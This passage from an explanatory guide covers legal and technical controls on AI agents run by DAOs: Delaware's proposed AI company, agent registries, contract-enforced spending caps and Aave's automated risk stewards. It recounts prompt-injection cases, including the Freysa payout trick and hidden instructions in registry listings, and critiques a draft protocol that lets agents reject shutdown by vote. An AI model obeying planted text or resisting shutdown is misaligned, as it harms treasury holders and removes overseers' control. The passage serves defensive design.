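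The form would also restrict the operator agent. An AIC could test its business only with "counterparties", a term the draft limits to entities. Read literally, the agent could pay a software company but not a freelance developer. The operator agent would become the manager of a company, even if that company only paid invoices. Under the principle that a new role needs a new approval, the DAO's members should vote on that change separately.

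### Capital and the liability shield

The member must put enough cash or short-term securities into the AIC at the start, and add more when necessary, to keep it "adequately capitalized". This means that the AIC:

- can continue as a going concern;
- has enough capital for the business it does;
- can pay its debts as they fall due;
- has assets worth more than its liabilities, including contingent ones, plus a minimum amount that the Secretary of State sets;
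- holds at least that minimum in cash or cash equivalents.

A DAO could not meet the cash requirement with its own governance tokens. The draft defines cash as money, currency or an unrestricted deposit balance, and cash equivalents as highly liquid securities with original maturities of three months or less. It does not mention stablecoins, tokens designed to keep a steady value against a currency, so a DAO that relies on them would need to ask the state whether they qualify.

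In return, the member is not liable for the AIC's debts merely because it is the member. If the AIC had adequate capital at the time of the act in question, a creditor also cannot hold the member liable solely by arguing that the AIC was the member's instrument, or by relying on agency law.

Even with adequate capital, the member is liable if it used the AIC for fraud or a wilful violation of law. "Wilful" here also covers conduct that the person should have known was of a prohibited kind. The member is also liable if it let the AIC do business that the member knew, or should have known, fell outside the company's stated purpose. Other law can still make the member liable for its own conduct, such as setting up the agent carelessly.

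If the DAO's LLC files a narrow statement of purpose, such as paying suppliers that token holders have approved, it risks liability when the agent pays anyone else. A broader purpose reduces this risk but tells outsiders less about what the agent may do.

Outsiders have reason to read the statement, because the draft deems them to know whatever is in the AIC's public filings. A supplier could hardly claim to have been misled about a deal plainly outside the filed purpose. Private limits instead fall under the ordinary rules of authority, because the draft makes the manager an agent of the AIC. The Innovation Attorney's *Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company* describes the bill as making an agent's contract binding only if a compliance system can prove the agent's authority, but the draft contains no such condition. The Innovation Attorney also acknowledges that a counterparty with no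 way to know of an internal limit could probably still hold the company to the contract. If the example DAO wants the limits in the operating agreement, the AIC's internal rulebook, to count against suppliers, it should therefore give them a copy.

### What the agent knows and intends

Many legal claims depend on what a defendant knew or intended, and a plaintiff could struggle to prove either about software. The draft deals with this through two presumptions:

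1. The agent and the AIC know any fact that the agent possesses, retains or can derive from its structure, abilities and training.
2. The agent intended its acts, along with any consequences that an ordinarily prudent person could reasonably foresee.

The first presumption could cover an enormous range of facts if the agent is a language model trained on much of the public internet. Suppose the operator agent pays a deposit to a supplier whose bankruptcy was reported before the model's training ended. The AIC would presumably have to show that the agent did not know about the bankruptcy, even if nobody had asked the agent to check. The draft does not specify what evidence would rebut the presumption.

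The presumption of knowledge does not extend to the member, so a plaintiff who wants to get past the liability shield must still prove what the DAO's LLC knew or should have known. That could be difficult if hundreds of token holders each knew a little.

### Records that the public may not see

The agent must document its every action in a signed record. Making that record trustworthy is a technical problem for the audit rules. The member must also document its own actions, which for a DAO would probably mean keeping records of the votes that instruct its LLC. The participant must keep the business records of the trial for at least two years after leaving it.

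Two years may be too short a time to keep an agent's records. After an AIC dissolves and publishes a notice to creditors, some of them have three years to sue. If a supplier sues in the third year, the participant could already have lawfully deleted the records.

The operating agreement must also summarise the agent's structure, abilities and training. The member can change any of these without amending the agreement, unless the change would make the summary wrong. A vague summary would therefore let the operator replace one language model with another without an amendment. The DAO can prevent this by naming the exact model and version in the summary.

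The public might never see the summary. The public certificate that creates an AIC can contain only a short list of items, such as the company's name and purpose. Records that participants submit to the regulators are exempt from Delaware's public records law, although regulators can share them with other agencies and a grand jury can subpoena them. Quinn treats this exemption as the main transparency question about the proposal.

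The exemption would be awkward for a DAO, because its members are often anonymous people from the general public. After regulators share investigation results or a complaint about a participant with another agency, the draft bars the participant from disclosing that information to the general public unless the law requires it. The DAO's LLC might then be unable to post the findings about its own agent on the forum where members decide whether to keep using it.

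### Power to end the test

An applicant must swear that it has the technical and operational ability to terminate its agent. A DAO whose agent runs through a smart contract that nobody can pause could not truthfully swear this, so it would need to add a way to stop the agent before applying.

The Secretary of State, or a designee, could immediately suspend or revoke participation and order the AIC dissolved. They would need reasonable grounds to believe that the participant had broken the law, was about to do so, or had gone outside the approved test. Other grounds would include harm to Delaware's interests. A participant could appeal to the committee but could not take the committee's decision to a court.

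If the AIC loses its manager, the member must run the business itself and appoint another agent within 30 days. The example DAO would need people ready to pay invoices by hand, or its suppliers would go unpaid during every suspension.

### Disagreement over the shield

The case for the AIC comes mainly from two people helping to create it. John Nay runs Norm Ai, the company that leads the industry side of the project, and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State. In *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (2026), they argue that a ban on companies run by AI agents would not work. They say that if the United States offers no legal form for these companies, the activity will move offshore or onto anonymous infrastructure that no court can reach. They also argue that a legal entity gives injured parties a definite defendant with capital behind it,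 and that its records make the agent's conduct traceable.

The argument has some force for DAOs, since several already operate on the kind of infrastructure that Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez worry about. But creditors can also pursue an ordinary LLC. Whether an AIC would serve them better depends largely on the minimum capital, which the draft leaves blank. Delaware also has a financial interest. Patibanda-Sanchez told a meeting in June that a new type of entity would be a "huge benefit" to state revenues, Spotlight Delaware reported.

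Critics disagree about whether the shield is too strong or too weak. Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, called it excessively generous and thinly justified, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). Jenkins (2026), in *Alternative Entities*, mentions that Ann Lipton, who writes about business law, questions whether the AIC would give owners the protection Delaware intends, but does not give her reasons.

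One possible reason for Lipton's doubt is that the draft requires the member to keep the AIC's assets above its liabilities and lets creditors enforce that duty. If a court ordered an AIC with $500,000 to pay $2 million in damages, a creditor could argue that the member must supply the missing $1.5 million, plus the minimum capital. Under the draft's section on liability, however, the member is not liable for the AIC's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise" merely because it is the member. A court would have to reconcile the two provisions. If it enforced the duty to contribute in full, the member would have little protection from the AIC's debts. The DAO's LLC, as the member, would have to pay from the treasury, though the LLC would still protect its token holders.

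The Innovation Attorney also questions whether courts in other states would respect the shield when one of their own residents sues.

James Comer, the Republican chair of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor on 26 October 2026 to request documents about safety assessments and industry involvement. TechSpot reported that he warned the investigation could lead to federal legislation restricting state AI initiatives. The inquiry may not continue in this form, since CBS News' *Top Oversight Democrat sends letters to 12 people close to Trump* (2026) names Robert Garcia, a Democrat, as the committee's expected next chair.

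### Who bears the 200,000-dollar loss

Whatever the DAO's legal form, its first remedy is to recover the 200,000 dollars from the supplier, because someone who receives money by mistake usually has to return it. The legal form matters when the supplier cannot or will not repay the money, or when the mistake also harms someone else. Suppose another supplier says the DAO owes it money, and the DAO refuses to pay.

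| | No legal entity | DAO entity | AIC owned by a DAO entity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who loses the 200,000 dollars at first | All token holders, through the treasury | The entity | The AIC, and through it the DAO entity |
| Who can demand it back | The DAO, if someone can act for it in court | The entity | The AIC, in a case that its member brings |
| Whom the other supplier can sue | The DAO, and perhaps any member who counts as a partner | The entity | The AIC, and its member if an exception applies |
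| What a token holder can lose | Possibly personal assets | Usually only the value of the tokens | Usually only the value of the tokens |

With **no legal entity**, the overpayment costs the members 0.2 cents per token, which is a bearable 4,000 dollars for someone with 2 million tokens. The other supplier's claim is more dangerous, because one member whose name the supplier happens to know could have to pay all of it.

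With a **DAO entity**, the 200,000 dollars is still lost, but the other supplier can claim only against the entity's assets. The entity can also seek compensation from the agent's operator. If the operator charges 5,000 dollars a month and its contract limits its liability to a year's fees, it would have to repay at most 60,000 dollars, and the DAO would bear at least 140,000.

With an AIC, the result depends on how much capital it has left. Suppose the DAO's LLC has put in 600,000 dollars, the state's minimum is 100,000, and the AIC owes other suppliers 300,000 on top of the 50,000-dollar invoice. Its assets of 600,000 dollars exceed the 450,000 total of its liabilities and the minimum. After the agent pays the supplier 250,000 dollars, the AIC has 350,000 in cash but needs more than 400,000 in assets. Its claim against the overpaid supplier counts as an asset, so the AIC still passes this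 test if the claim is worth more than 50,000 dollars. If the supplier has disappeared and the claim is worthless, the DAO's LLC has to add a little over 50,000 dollars. Until it does, the LLC has weaker protection against claims about what the AIC does next.

The presumptions could even make the money harder to recover. The invoice was among the agent's inputs, so the supplier might argue that the AIC knew the correct price and intended to pay more. The AIC would have to show, probably from the agent's own records, that the payment was a mistake.

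For this kind of error, an AIC would not save the DAO much. It would limit any single payout by the agent to the AIC's own balance, but the DAO could do that more cheaply by giving the agent a small wallet. An AIC is more useful against large claims from outsiders, if courts uphold the shield. No such company is available yet, so the example DAO would do best to form an ordinary entity now.

### Writing the rule

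The DAO needs someone to answer to outsiders for the agent's actions and someone to answer to the DAO itself. The DAO's legal entity can answer to outsiders, since it owns the treasury and signs the contracts. The company that operates the agent is usually the best candidate to answer to the DAO, because it can change the agent's instructions and fix what went wrong. A volunteer who can do neither would be taking the blame for someone else's decisions, and probably could not repay 200,000 dollars.

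The responsible party should sign a contract accepting the role under its legal name. A long-standing pseudonym may be enough for a human delegate, but a court cannot easily enforce a debt against a pseudonym. The contract should also require the party to back this commitment with money. If the operator agent can pay out 250,000 dollars before a person checks its work, a liability limit of 60,000 dollars covers less than a quarter of the possible loss.

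The example DAO might adopt this rule:

> The operating company answers to the DAO's legal entity for the operator agent. It will repay any loss from a payment that the agent makes outside its mandate, up to 250,000 dollars, and will keep a deposit or insurance for that amount. It remains liable for payments made before another company replaces it. The agent may make payments only while a responsible party is in place.

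The operator will probably charge more for accepting this responsibility, and may refuse to cover losses that the DAO's own instructions caused. That exception is fair, but the contract should require the operator to prove that the instructions caused the loss, since the operator controls the agent and can better explain what happened. If no operator will accept the role at a price the DAO can afford, the members can still use the agent, but they should give it only as much money as they are willing to lose.

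## Registering an agent and limiting its powers

Once members have decided how much money they are willing to lose, a smart contract can limit an agent to that amount. But the contract identifies the agent only by its key, the secret code that signs its transactions, so it treats anyone or anything holding the key as the same agent. A DAO therefore needs a record of the agents it has admitted, and limits that still work if the record is wrong.

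### Admitting an agent

The agent should get its key last. The company that operates it first applies and fills in a record. Reviewers then check the record and test the agent, and members vote on its role and limits. The DAO's contract gives the key its permissions only after that vote, and only for a fixed period. If the key came first, members would be voting on an agent that was already paying the DAO's bills, and they would be reluctant to turn it off.

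For the example DAO's operator agent, the record might contain:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Responsible party | The operating company, under its legal name |
| Model | Exact name and version |
| Instructions | Full standing text, including anything the agent keeps in memory |
| Tools | Invoice reader and payment function, nothing else |
| Role | Operator |
| Mandate | Pay invoices due under contracts that members have approved |
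| Permissions | Pay listed suppliers, up to 50,000 dollars a day |
| Expiry | Six months after admission |

*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) argues that an agent's identity should link its operator, service address, model or software version, wallet authority, permitted tasks and evidence of past behaviour, and that a name or wallet address alone is not enough.

Operators may object to publishing an agent's instructions, since a fraudster could study them for weaknesses. The DAO can instead publish a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text, and show the text to reviewers in confidence. Members could then tell whether the instructions had changed, but would have to trust the reviewers about what they contain.

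### The ERC-8004 registries

A DAO can keep these records on its own forum or in a shared directory. In August 2025, De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) proposed *ERC-8004*, a draft standard for listing AI agents on Ethereum and compatible blockchains. Ethereum's specification, *ERC 8004*, describes three registries that should help people and agents choose agents from organisations they have no prior reason to trust.

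The **identity registry** gives each agent a numbered token that points to a registration file. The file contains the agent's name, a description and the addresses where others can reach it. Whoever owns the token owns the listing and can transfer it to someone else.

The **reputation registry** collects feedback from clients. Under the specification, clients score an agent from 0 to 100 after the agent has signed a permission allowing them to. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the version in use instead accepts scores on any scale, with a free-form label such as "uptime", and stops an agent's controllers from rating it.

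The **validation registry** is for independent checks of an agent's work. The agent's owner asks a named validator to check a job, and the validator posts the result. The validator might run the job again, with money at stake if it cheats, or check a technical proof of how the agent did the work. This would probably be the most useful registry for a DAO, but Xiong and colleagues found no confirmed deployment on the main networks up to 13 May 2026.

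According to the specification, a listing cannot guarantee that an agent's advertised abilities work or that the agent is harmless. The registration file has no required field for the model or its instructions. If the file sits at an ordinary web address, the owner can rewrite it without leaving a trace on the blockchain. A DAO can prevent this by requiring an address derived from the file's contents, so that a changed file needs a new address. Even then, somebody could put a different agent behind the same listing. Another draft standard on Ethereum's site gives this as a reason for not attaching identity directly to agents.

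Xiong and colleagues studied about 173,000 agent listings on three blockchains, and most were placeholders. Only 3 per cent on Ethereum, 4 per cent on BNB Smart Chain and 15 per cent on Base had a valid file and at least one working address. Reputation was also unreliable. The median cost of faking or ruining a reputation was 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two. The researchers flagged 59 to 91 per cent of reviewers as apparently coordinated fakes, depending on the blockchain. Removing their feedback left 87 per cent of the rated agents on Base with no valid feedback.

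These figures cover only the first few months, and a serious operator's listing may be accurate. But the example DAO should not admit an agent just because it has a listing or a high score. It could use the listing as a public pointer to the DAO's own record of the agent, and watch for a new owner or file address, both of which the registry records on the blockchain.

### Changes that need a new admission

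Admitting an agent would mean little if its operator could replace the model the next day. One proposal, *AI Governance and Accountability Protocol (AIGA)* (Aylward, 2026), distinguishes between updates to an agent's data, its application logic, its core model and the protected software that enforces its rules. A new core model would need human review and recertification. Aylward submitted AIGA individually as an Internet-Draft, which is a working document of the Internet Engineering Task Force and not a standard. The draft expired on 30 July 2026.

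A DAO should always require an agent to be readmitted when its model version changes, even if the provider keeps the same product name. Providers eventually retire old versions, so the operator should apply to have the replacement admitted well before the old version is retired, or the agent may have to stop.

A change to the agent's **standing instructions** should also require readmission, but the data it handles each day, such as a new invoice, should not. A saved note to trust one supplier's invoices counts as an instruction, even if the agent wrote it.

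A new tool can change what an agent is able to do even when the model stays the same. If the operator agent gained access to email, for example, it could start promising contracts to suppliers. Removing a tool or lowering a limit is usually safe enough to do at once and report afterwards. A new responsible party should go to the members for approval, as a new role does.

Holding a full vote on every minor correction would exhaust members, so reviewers could approve small edits to an agent's instructions after repeating the admission tests. Members would still vote on new models, tools and roles. Aylward proposes automating some of this with a panel of five AI systems, which could approve low-risk updates but would send any disputed update to a human board. Many small approved changes can add up to a large one, a risk Aylward also lists. Reviewers should therefore compare each new version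 with the one members last voted on, not just with the previous edit.

The DAO relies on the operating company's contractual duty to announce changes to the model until it has proof of which model ran. The audit rules cover that proof.

### Why limits cannot depend on the model's judgement

An operator cannot fully rely on instructing its agent never to pay more than 50,000 dollars a day. A language model receives both its instructions and the documents it works on as text, and has no fully reliable way to tell them apart, so it may treat a sentence in an invoice as an instruction.

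In November 2024 an agent called Freysa controlled a prize fund and had instructions never to release it. Members of the public paid to send it messages. After hundreds of failed attempts, one player won about 47,000 dollars in ether by persuading the model that its function for paying money out was meant for receiving money. An instruction can therefore withstand hundreds of messages and still fail. Freysa was a game designed to invite such attempts, so it does not show how often they succeed elsewhere.

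There is weaker evidence of a larger loss outside a game. According to a post in the *ERC-8004* discussion on the Ethereum Magicians forum, planted text caused a loss of more than 150,000 dollars involving Bankr, an AI trading assistant. The post gives few details, and its author was promoting a security standard. The post's author also argues that planted text is worse on a blockchain because nobody can delete it. That may be true, but an operator can still stop its agent from reading the text.

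The security firm Snyk has warned about a software add-on that lets agents search the ERC-8004 registries (skills.sh, *erc-8004*, 2026). The add-on has agents read descriptions and feedback written by outsiders, which could contain hidden instructions. If the operator agent used the add-on to vet a supplier, it might read instructions that the supplier had hidden there.

Allen and colleagues argue that safeguards inside models will not be enough as agents gain autonomy and access to infrastructure, and that the surrounding system must also provide defences. Models may well become harder to mislead, but a fraudster can keep sending invoices until one works, so the DAO needs a limit on the agent's powers that no invoice can change.

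### What a smart contract can enforce

The agent's key should only be able to send requests to a contract, which checks each one and either carries it out or rejects it, so that the key never controls the treasury directly. *Toward Web 4.0* describes this check as a function that takes the agent, the transaction and the current state of the blockchain, and returns "allow" or "deny". The state matters because a payment of 20,000 dollars may be fine in the morning but not in the afternoon, after the agent has spent 40,000.

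For the operator agent, the contract could allow a payment of *x* dollars only if

*x* + *S* ≤ 50,000,

where *S* is what the agent has spent in the past 24 hours. It would also check that the recipient is an approved supplier and that the agent's permission has not expired. An invoice with altered payment details would then fail even if the agent believed it, because the new address would not be on the list. The agent must not be able to edit the list.

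Other limits control speed. A rate limit sets how often an agent may act, or how far it may move a setting each time. A delay holds an action for a set period so that a person can cancel it. Delays suit large or unusual payments, provided someone is watching for them.

These controls are software too, and may have bugs. *Toward Web 4.0* found that only 2 of 13 Ethereum standards made directly for AI agents had been finalised. A draft standard can still work well in practice, but a DAO should have the contract that enforces the limits audited at least as carefully as the agent itself.

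### Aave's risk stewards

Aave is a lending service on several blockchains. Its DAO decides how much of each token people may deposit and borrow, and on what terms. According to the *Aave Governance Process Document v1*, an ordinary proposal takes at least 19 days. That is too slow for some market conditions, so the DAO lets "risk stewards" change certain settings without a vote, within limits that smart contracts enforce.

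People run some of these stewards. Until April 2026, software from Chaos Labs, a risk-analysis firm, ran others. LlamaRisk, another such firm, lists the main limits in *Risk Stewards Cooldown Reduction & Umbrella Pauser Role Reassignment*:

| Setting | Largest single change | Minimum wait |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on deposits or loans of a token | 100 per cent of the current cap | 72 hours |
| Base interest rate | 1 percentage point | 72 hours |
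| Extra interest when most of a token is out on loan | 20 percentage points | 72 hours |
| Share of collateral's value that people can borrow | 0.5 percentage points | 72 hours |
| Price ceiling for tokens that earn staking rewards | 5 per cent | 72 hours |

The limits are tightest where a change could do the most harm to existing borrowers. For example, a steward can double the cap on loans of a token, but can lower the share of collateral that people can borrow against by only half a percentage point.

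Automated stewards had tighter limits than people. The proposal to automate cap increases, reproduced on the governance site Goverland, allowed increases of up to 30 per cent at a time, with the same three-day wait. For interest rates, the software could make smaller but more frequent changes. The *Risk Agents maintenance proposal* allows one rate on WETH, a form of ether, to change by up to 1.5 percentage points every eight hours. Nine such changes in 72 hours would total 13.5 points, below the 20 points that people could change at once.

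Chaos Labs' *Chaos Agents* explains that before applying a recommendation, the contract checked that the recommendation had not expired or already been applied, that enough time had passed and that no emergency stop was active. According to *Chaos Risk Agents*, each automated steward received only the permissions its task required. *AGRS (Risk Stewards) migration to Risk Agents* states that only Aave's governance could change the permitted ranges, so the software could not loosen its own limits.

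Percentage limits are weaker than they look because changes compound. If a steward doubled a cap every three days, the cap would be 1,024 times its original size after ten changes, in less than a month. Ten increases of 30 per cent would make it about 14 times its original size. LlamaRisk has proposed cutting the wait between changes to 36 hours for caps and some interest rates, arguing that the limit on each change would stay the same. It would, but a steward could then double a cap twice as often. A DAO that uses percentage limits should add an absolute maximum that only members can raise.

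Even a single increase within the permitted limits may be too large. A commenter on *Risk Stewards* (2026), a notice of changes to deposit caps, warned that sudden large increases could give attackers an opportunity. But many actual changes are well within the limits. In July, LlamaRisk's *Risk Stewards* (2026) recommended raising the borrowing cap for one token from 571 million to 700 million, a 23 per cent increase.

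### How permitted values caused a loss

On 10 March 2026 an automated steward stayed within all its limits but still caused about 26 million dollars of wrongful liquidations (forced sales of borrowers' collateral).

The steward managed a price ceiling for wstETH, a token that represents ether earning staking rewards and so slowly gains value. The ceiling stops an attacker from inflating the token's price and borrowing against it. Aave's contract calculates it as

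ceiling = reference rate + allowance for growth since the reference date.

Chaos Labs' *Post-Mortem* (2026) traces the error to a contract that limited changes to the reference rate but not to its date. The software tried to set the rate to about 1.2282, the correct figure for seven days earlier. The contract let the rate rise by only 3 per cent every three days, so it went from 1.1572 to 1.1919, while the date moved to seven days earlier. The contract then added seven days of growth to a rate that was much too low, and arrived at a ceiling of about 1.1939.

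This was about 2.85 per cent below the market rate, so Aave undervalued the collateral of everyone who had borrowed against wstETH. Thirty-four accounts with little margin lost their positions. LlamaRisk later put their losses at about 1.03 million dollars. Chaos Labs said that Aave would compensate the borrowers, partly from its treasury.

The 3 per cent limit was meant to prevent harm, but it helped cause this failure because it applied to only one of two numbers that had to change together. Chaos Labs blamed the on-chain configuration and said its software's design was sound. LlamaRisk's *Post-Mortem* (2026) blamed the software, since the limit was fixed and publicly known. LlamaRisk was a competing provider and later took over much of Chaos Labs' work, but it has the better argument, because software that must work within a limit should take that limit into account.

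This was the steward's first update. LlamaRisk pointed out that a trial run on a copy of the blockchain would have exposed the fault. It also recommended that reviewers ask what would happen if an agent made the most extreme update its limits allow, a question that any admission test should include. Neither post-mortem describes the steward as a language model, but the contract would have accepted the same two values from one.

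LlamaRisk also reported that, a few weeks earlier, an automated steward for interest rates had kept a rate below its own stated minimum for more than 125 hours. LlamaRisk could see the results on the blockchain but could not inspect the software that produced them. The contract should enforce any minimum that matters.

Chaos Labs' software published no updates after 8 April 2026. LlamaRisk said in *Ensuring Continuity of Aave's Risk Management* (2026) that it would prepare a proposal to remove the software's remaining access. An expiry date would have ended that access even if nobody had remembered to remove it.

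### Limits tiered by risk

Aave sets limits for each kind of action, while AIGA places each agent in one of five tiers based on factors such as its potential for harm, its autonomy and whether its actions are reversible. A chatbot in the lowest tier would only have to keep records for audit and report once a day. A trading bot, two tiers up, would need approval for critical operations and have to report every five minutes. In the highest tier, which includes weapons, a human would have to be involved.

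Tiers can help a DAO decide how thoroughly to review an agent. The example DAO's adviser agent might need a short test, while its operator agent might need a security audit. But tiers are too coarse for setting permissions, because one agent can do both harmless and dangerous things. Paying a known supplier 200 dollars is routine, but adding a new supplier to the approved list could let a fraudster in. AIGA partly allows for this by also classifying actions.

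Aylward's sample spending policy approves payments of up to 1,000 dollars automatically, sends larger ones to a finance board and forbids cryptocurrency transactions. The ban would prevent the operator agent from doing its job if the DAO paid suppliers in tokens. More seriously, the sample sets no daily limit on total spending, so an agent could pay out 250,000 dollars in 250 automatically approved payments.

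AIGA also relies on a network of regional authorities, and on cloud companies and internet providers to block agents that break the rules. A DAO cannot create such a system alone. It also should not copy the provision that lets agents in the top two tiers reject a shutdown order by a vote of more than 75 per cent. Aylward intends this to protect against a compromised authority, but it could also stop people from shutting down agents that have gone wrong together.

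### The most the operator agent can lose

If the operator agent can spend 50,000 dollars a day and a person reviews its payments every three days, the most it can pay out wrongly between reviews is

50,000 × 3 = 150,000 dollars,

or 0.375 per cent of the 40-million-dollar treasury. This holds however badly the agent behaves, as long as the contract works and the reviewer stops the agent on finding a problem.

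The contract must count spending over the previous 24 hours, as in the formula above. If it reset the total at midnight, a review period from Monday noon to Thursday noon would include parts of four days, and the agent could spend 200,000 dollars. A skipped review would double the possible loss. To prevent this, the contract can suspend the agent's permission after three days unless the reviewer renews it. Suppliers may then have to wait if the reviewer falls ill, so the DAO should appoint a substitute.

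The cap also reduces what the operating company has to guarantee. With at most 150,000 dollars at risk between reviews instead of 250,000, the DAO could accept a smaller deposit and perhaps negotiate a lower fee. It should still keep some margin in the deposit, because the cap limits only direct payments.

### Losses the cap misses

**Token approvals** can get around a spending cap. On Ethereum, an account can authorise another address to withdraw its tokens later. The approval moves no tokens, so a contract that counts only payments would not count it towards the cap. If the operator agent could make the treasury grant an unlimited approval, the recipient could later take all the treasury's holdings of that token. The contract should block approvals or count the full approved amount as spending.

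**Bad prices** can let an agent spend more than its cap allows. Suppose the DAO pays suppliers in its own token, and the contract uses a price feed to convert payments into dollars. If the feed shows half the true price, the agent can spend 100,000 dollars a day while appearing to spend 50,000, and the possible loss between reviews rises to 300,000. *Toward Web 4.0* mentions a misconfigured price feed at Moonwell that caused a loss of 1.78 million dollars. An agent that trades can also stay within its cap and still sell tokens far too cheaply.

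An agent can also do damage without spending anything. Aave's steward changed two numbers, and a spending cap would not have applied to either change. The operator agent might agree to a two-year contract by email, leaving the DAO with a debt that blocking the payments would not cancel. It might also fail to pay a bill, and the DAO could then owe late fees or lose the supplier.

Finally, if each key has its own cap, the total possible loss grows with the number of keys. If the DAO later admitted two more operator agents with the same limit, it could lose 450,000 dollars between reviews, and one misleading invoice template might fool all three. A shared daily limit would keep the possible loss at 150,000 dollars.

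### Comparing limits on human signers

DAOs already limit the people who handle their money, often by requiring several signatures. Aave's human-run stewards need two signatures out of two to make a change. Since April 2026 the signers have been LlamaRisk, which recommends changes, and Aave Labs, which checks them. Either can block a change by refusing to sign, and one forum member asked what would happen if they disagreed about something critical.

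*Manual Risk Agents*, an earlier proposal, would have used a veto instead of a second signature. One firm would submit a change, the contract would hold it for a day, and LlamaRisk or an emergency committee could cancel it. This is faster if everyone agrees, but less safe if nobody is paying attention, because a change can take effect without anyone else approving it. The proposal would also have let the committee cut caps to the minimum without waiting. A DAO could likewise make an agent's powers quick to reduce and slow to increase.

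A second signature is useful because the second signer may notice what the first missed. Another copy of the operator agent would add much less as a second signer, since the same misleading invoice could fool both. A different model might help, but a person can phone the supplier and get information that neither model has.

People also fall for fake invoices and lose their keys, so the list of approved suppliers should apply to human signers too. The agent should have a lower spending cap than they do because it can repeat a mistake many times before anyone looks. In the example DAO, the contract would reject an $80,000 payment from the operator agent, and two members would have to check the invoice and sign the payment.

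## Setting and testing an alignment requirement

A spending cap limits what an agent can lose, but an agent can stay within every limit and still vote for bad proposals. The example DAO's delegate agent has no access to the treasury, so it can do harm only by casting 3 million votes for the wrong side, and a smart contract can't check which side is wrong. The DAO therefore needs an alignment requirement, a rule that an agent's decisions must serve its mandate and pass stated tests. Before writing one, members have to decide whom or what the agent should be aligned with.

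### Four possible targets

A delegate agent could follow the majority of tokens, the majority of voters, the wishes of each holder who delegated to it, or a written purpose.

Suppose a member proposes spending 10 million of the treasury's 40 million dollars on buying back the DAO's own tokens, which might raise their price. Apart from the agent, there are 200 voters, of whom the ten largest vote yes with 3.4 million tokens and the other 190 vote no with 1.6 million. Sixty holders have delegated to the agent. Twelve of them, with 1.8 million tokens, want the buyback, and 48, with 1.2 million, do not. The agent's mandate requires it to keep enough money for three years of approved contracts, which cost 12 million dollars a year. The buyback would leave 30 million, 6 million less than the 36 million required.

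| Target | How the agent votes | Final count (yes to no) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of tokens | 3 million yes | 6.4 million to 1.6 million | Passes |
| Majority of voters | 3 million no | 3.4 million to 4.6 million | Fails |
| Each delegator | 1.8 million yes, 1.2 million no | 5.2 million to 2.8 million | Passes |
| Written purpose | 3 million no | 3.4 million to 4.6 million | Fails |

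So the choice of target can decide the vote. On other proposals too, an agent that follows the token majority adds 3 million votes to whichever side large holders already favour. It also has to guess the majority before voting closes, probably from the running tally, so a large holder could vote early to attract the agent's votes.

A DAO can usually count only addresses, not people, which makes it hard to follow the majority of voters, even if that sounds more democratic. Someone who spread a few tokens over 300 wallets would outnumber all 200 of the other voters.

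Following each delegator is the most faithful option. However, delegators would have to form opinions, which they delegated to avoid doing, and the voting contract would have to let one address vote both for and against the same proposal.

A written purpose is easier to state in advance and to check afterwards. Holders can read it before they delegate and leave if they dislike the results. Someone still has to interpret it, and the agent will sometimes vote against the wishes of those who delegated most of its tokens, as it does here. It is probably the best choice for the example DAO.

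The other two agents have simpler targets. The adviser agent should include every fact that could change a reader's vote, such as a price rise, and the operator agent should pay what the DAO owes and nothing else. Reviewers can test both agents by counting the adviser's omissions and the operator's wrong payments.

### Following wishes or serving interests

Even "what the delegators want" can mean either the votes they would cast themselves or the votes their representative judges best. Political theorists call a representative who follows his own judgement a trustee. Edmund Burke defended this role in 1774, when he told the electors of Bristol that a representative owed them his judgement and would betray them by giving it up for their opinion.

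Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, tested both approaches on four language models, using 100 invented American voters. In one condition the model predicted how each person would vote on a policy. In the other it estimated how well off the person would be, on a scale from 0 to 100, over six successive five-year periods, once if the policy passed and once if it failed. A formula then combined the estimates:

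*U* = *u*₀ + α*u*₁ + α²*u*₂ + α³*u*₃ + α⁴*u*₄ + α⁵*u*₅,

where *u*₀ to *u*₅ are the scores for the six periods and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. The person's vote went to the option with the higher *U*. If a policy scores 40 at first and 60 in each later period, while the alternative scores 50 throughout, the policy loses 40 to 50 when α is 0 and wins 340 to 300 when α is 1.

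On policies that divide experts, weighting the long term moved votes towards the model's own default opinion. The share of votes matching that opinion rose from 62 to 73 per cent with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and from 63 to 83 per cent with the larger GPT-4o. Average support for more immigration across the models rose from 59 to 92 per cent. This makes sense because nobody can look up how a policy will affect someone in 25 years, so the model has to supply the answer.

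Long-term weighting also moved votes towards expert opinion where experts agree, for example on cutting carbon emissions. But the models' default opinions already matched the experts' on all of those policies, so the same pull towards the defaults could explain the change. Because the voters were fictional, the experiment could not measure how well a model predicts real people.

American social policy is very different from a DAO's treasury, but a mandate to "do what is best for the DAO in the long run" still leaves a lot of room for the model's own leanings, much more than a mandate to "keep three years of contract payments in the treasury".

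### The DAO-AI study

*DAO-AI* (Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues, 2025) used the vaguer kind of instruction. It ran an agent on 3,383 past proposals from eight DAOs: Aave, Uniswap, Lido, Balancer, Arbitrum, 1inch, Metis and Aura. For each proposal, software collected the text, the mood of the forum discussion, the voting pattern, the results of similar proposals and market data. GPT-4o-mini then cast a hypothetical vote, under an instruction to choose the option that would "maximize the organization's long-term growth", and wrote a justification.

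The agent chose the winning option on 92.5 per cent of proposals. The study also scored each choice in two other ways:

- token agreement = voting power cast for the agent's choice ÷ all voting power cast;
- headcount agreement = voters who made the agent's choice ÷ all voters.

If the agent had recommended the buyback in the example DAO, its token agreement among the other voters would have been 3.4 ÷ 5, or 68 per cent, and its headcount agreement 10 ÷ 200, or 5 per cent. Across all the real proposals, token agreement averaged 91.2 per cent and headcount agreement 90.8 per cent.

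*Toward Web 4.0* calls this the most systematic evaluation to date and says it suggests that current models can already approximate the median voter. The detailed results don't support a conclusion that strong.

### What the agent's score should be compared with

The study's main comparison is with human voters who had voted on at least five proposals. On average, they picked the winner 76.6 per cent of the time, about 16 percentage points less than the agent.

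That average counts every voter equally, whichever proposals they voted on. Someone who votes only on controversial proposals will often lose, while the agent also voted on all the easy ones. People also aren't trying to match the result, so a member who opposes every pay rise on principle may lose constantly without being a bad voter.

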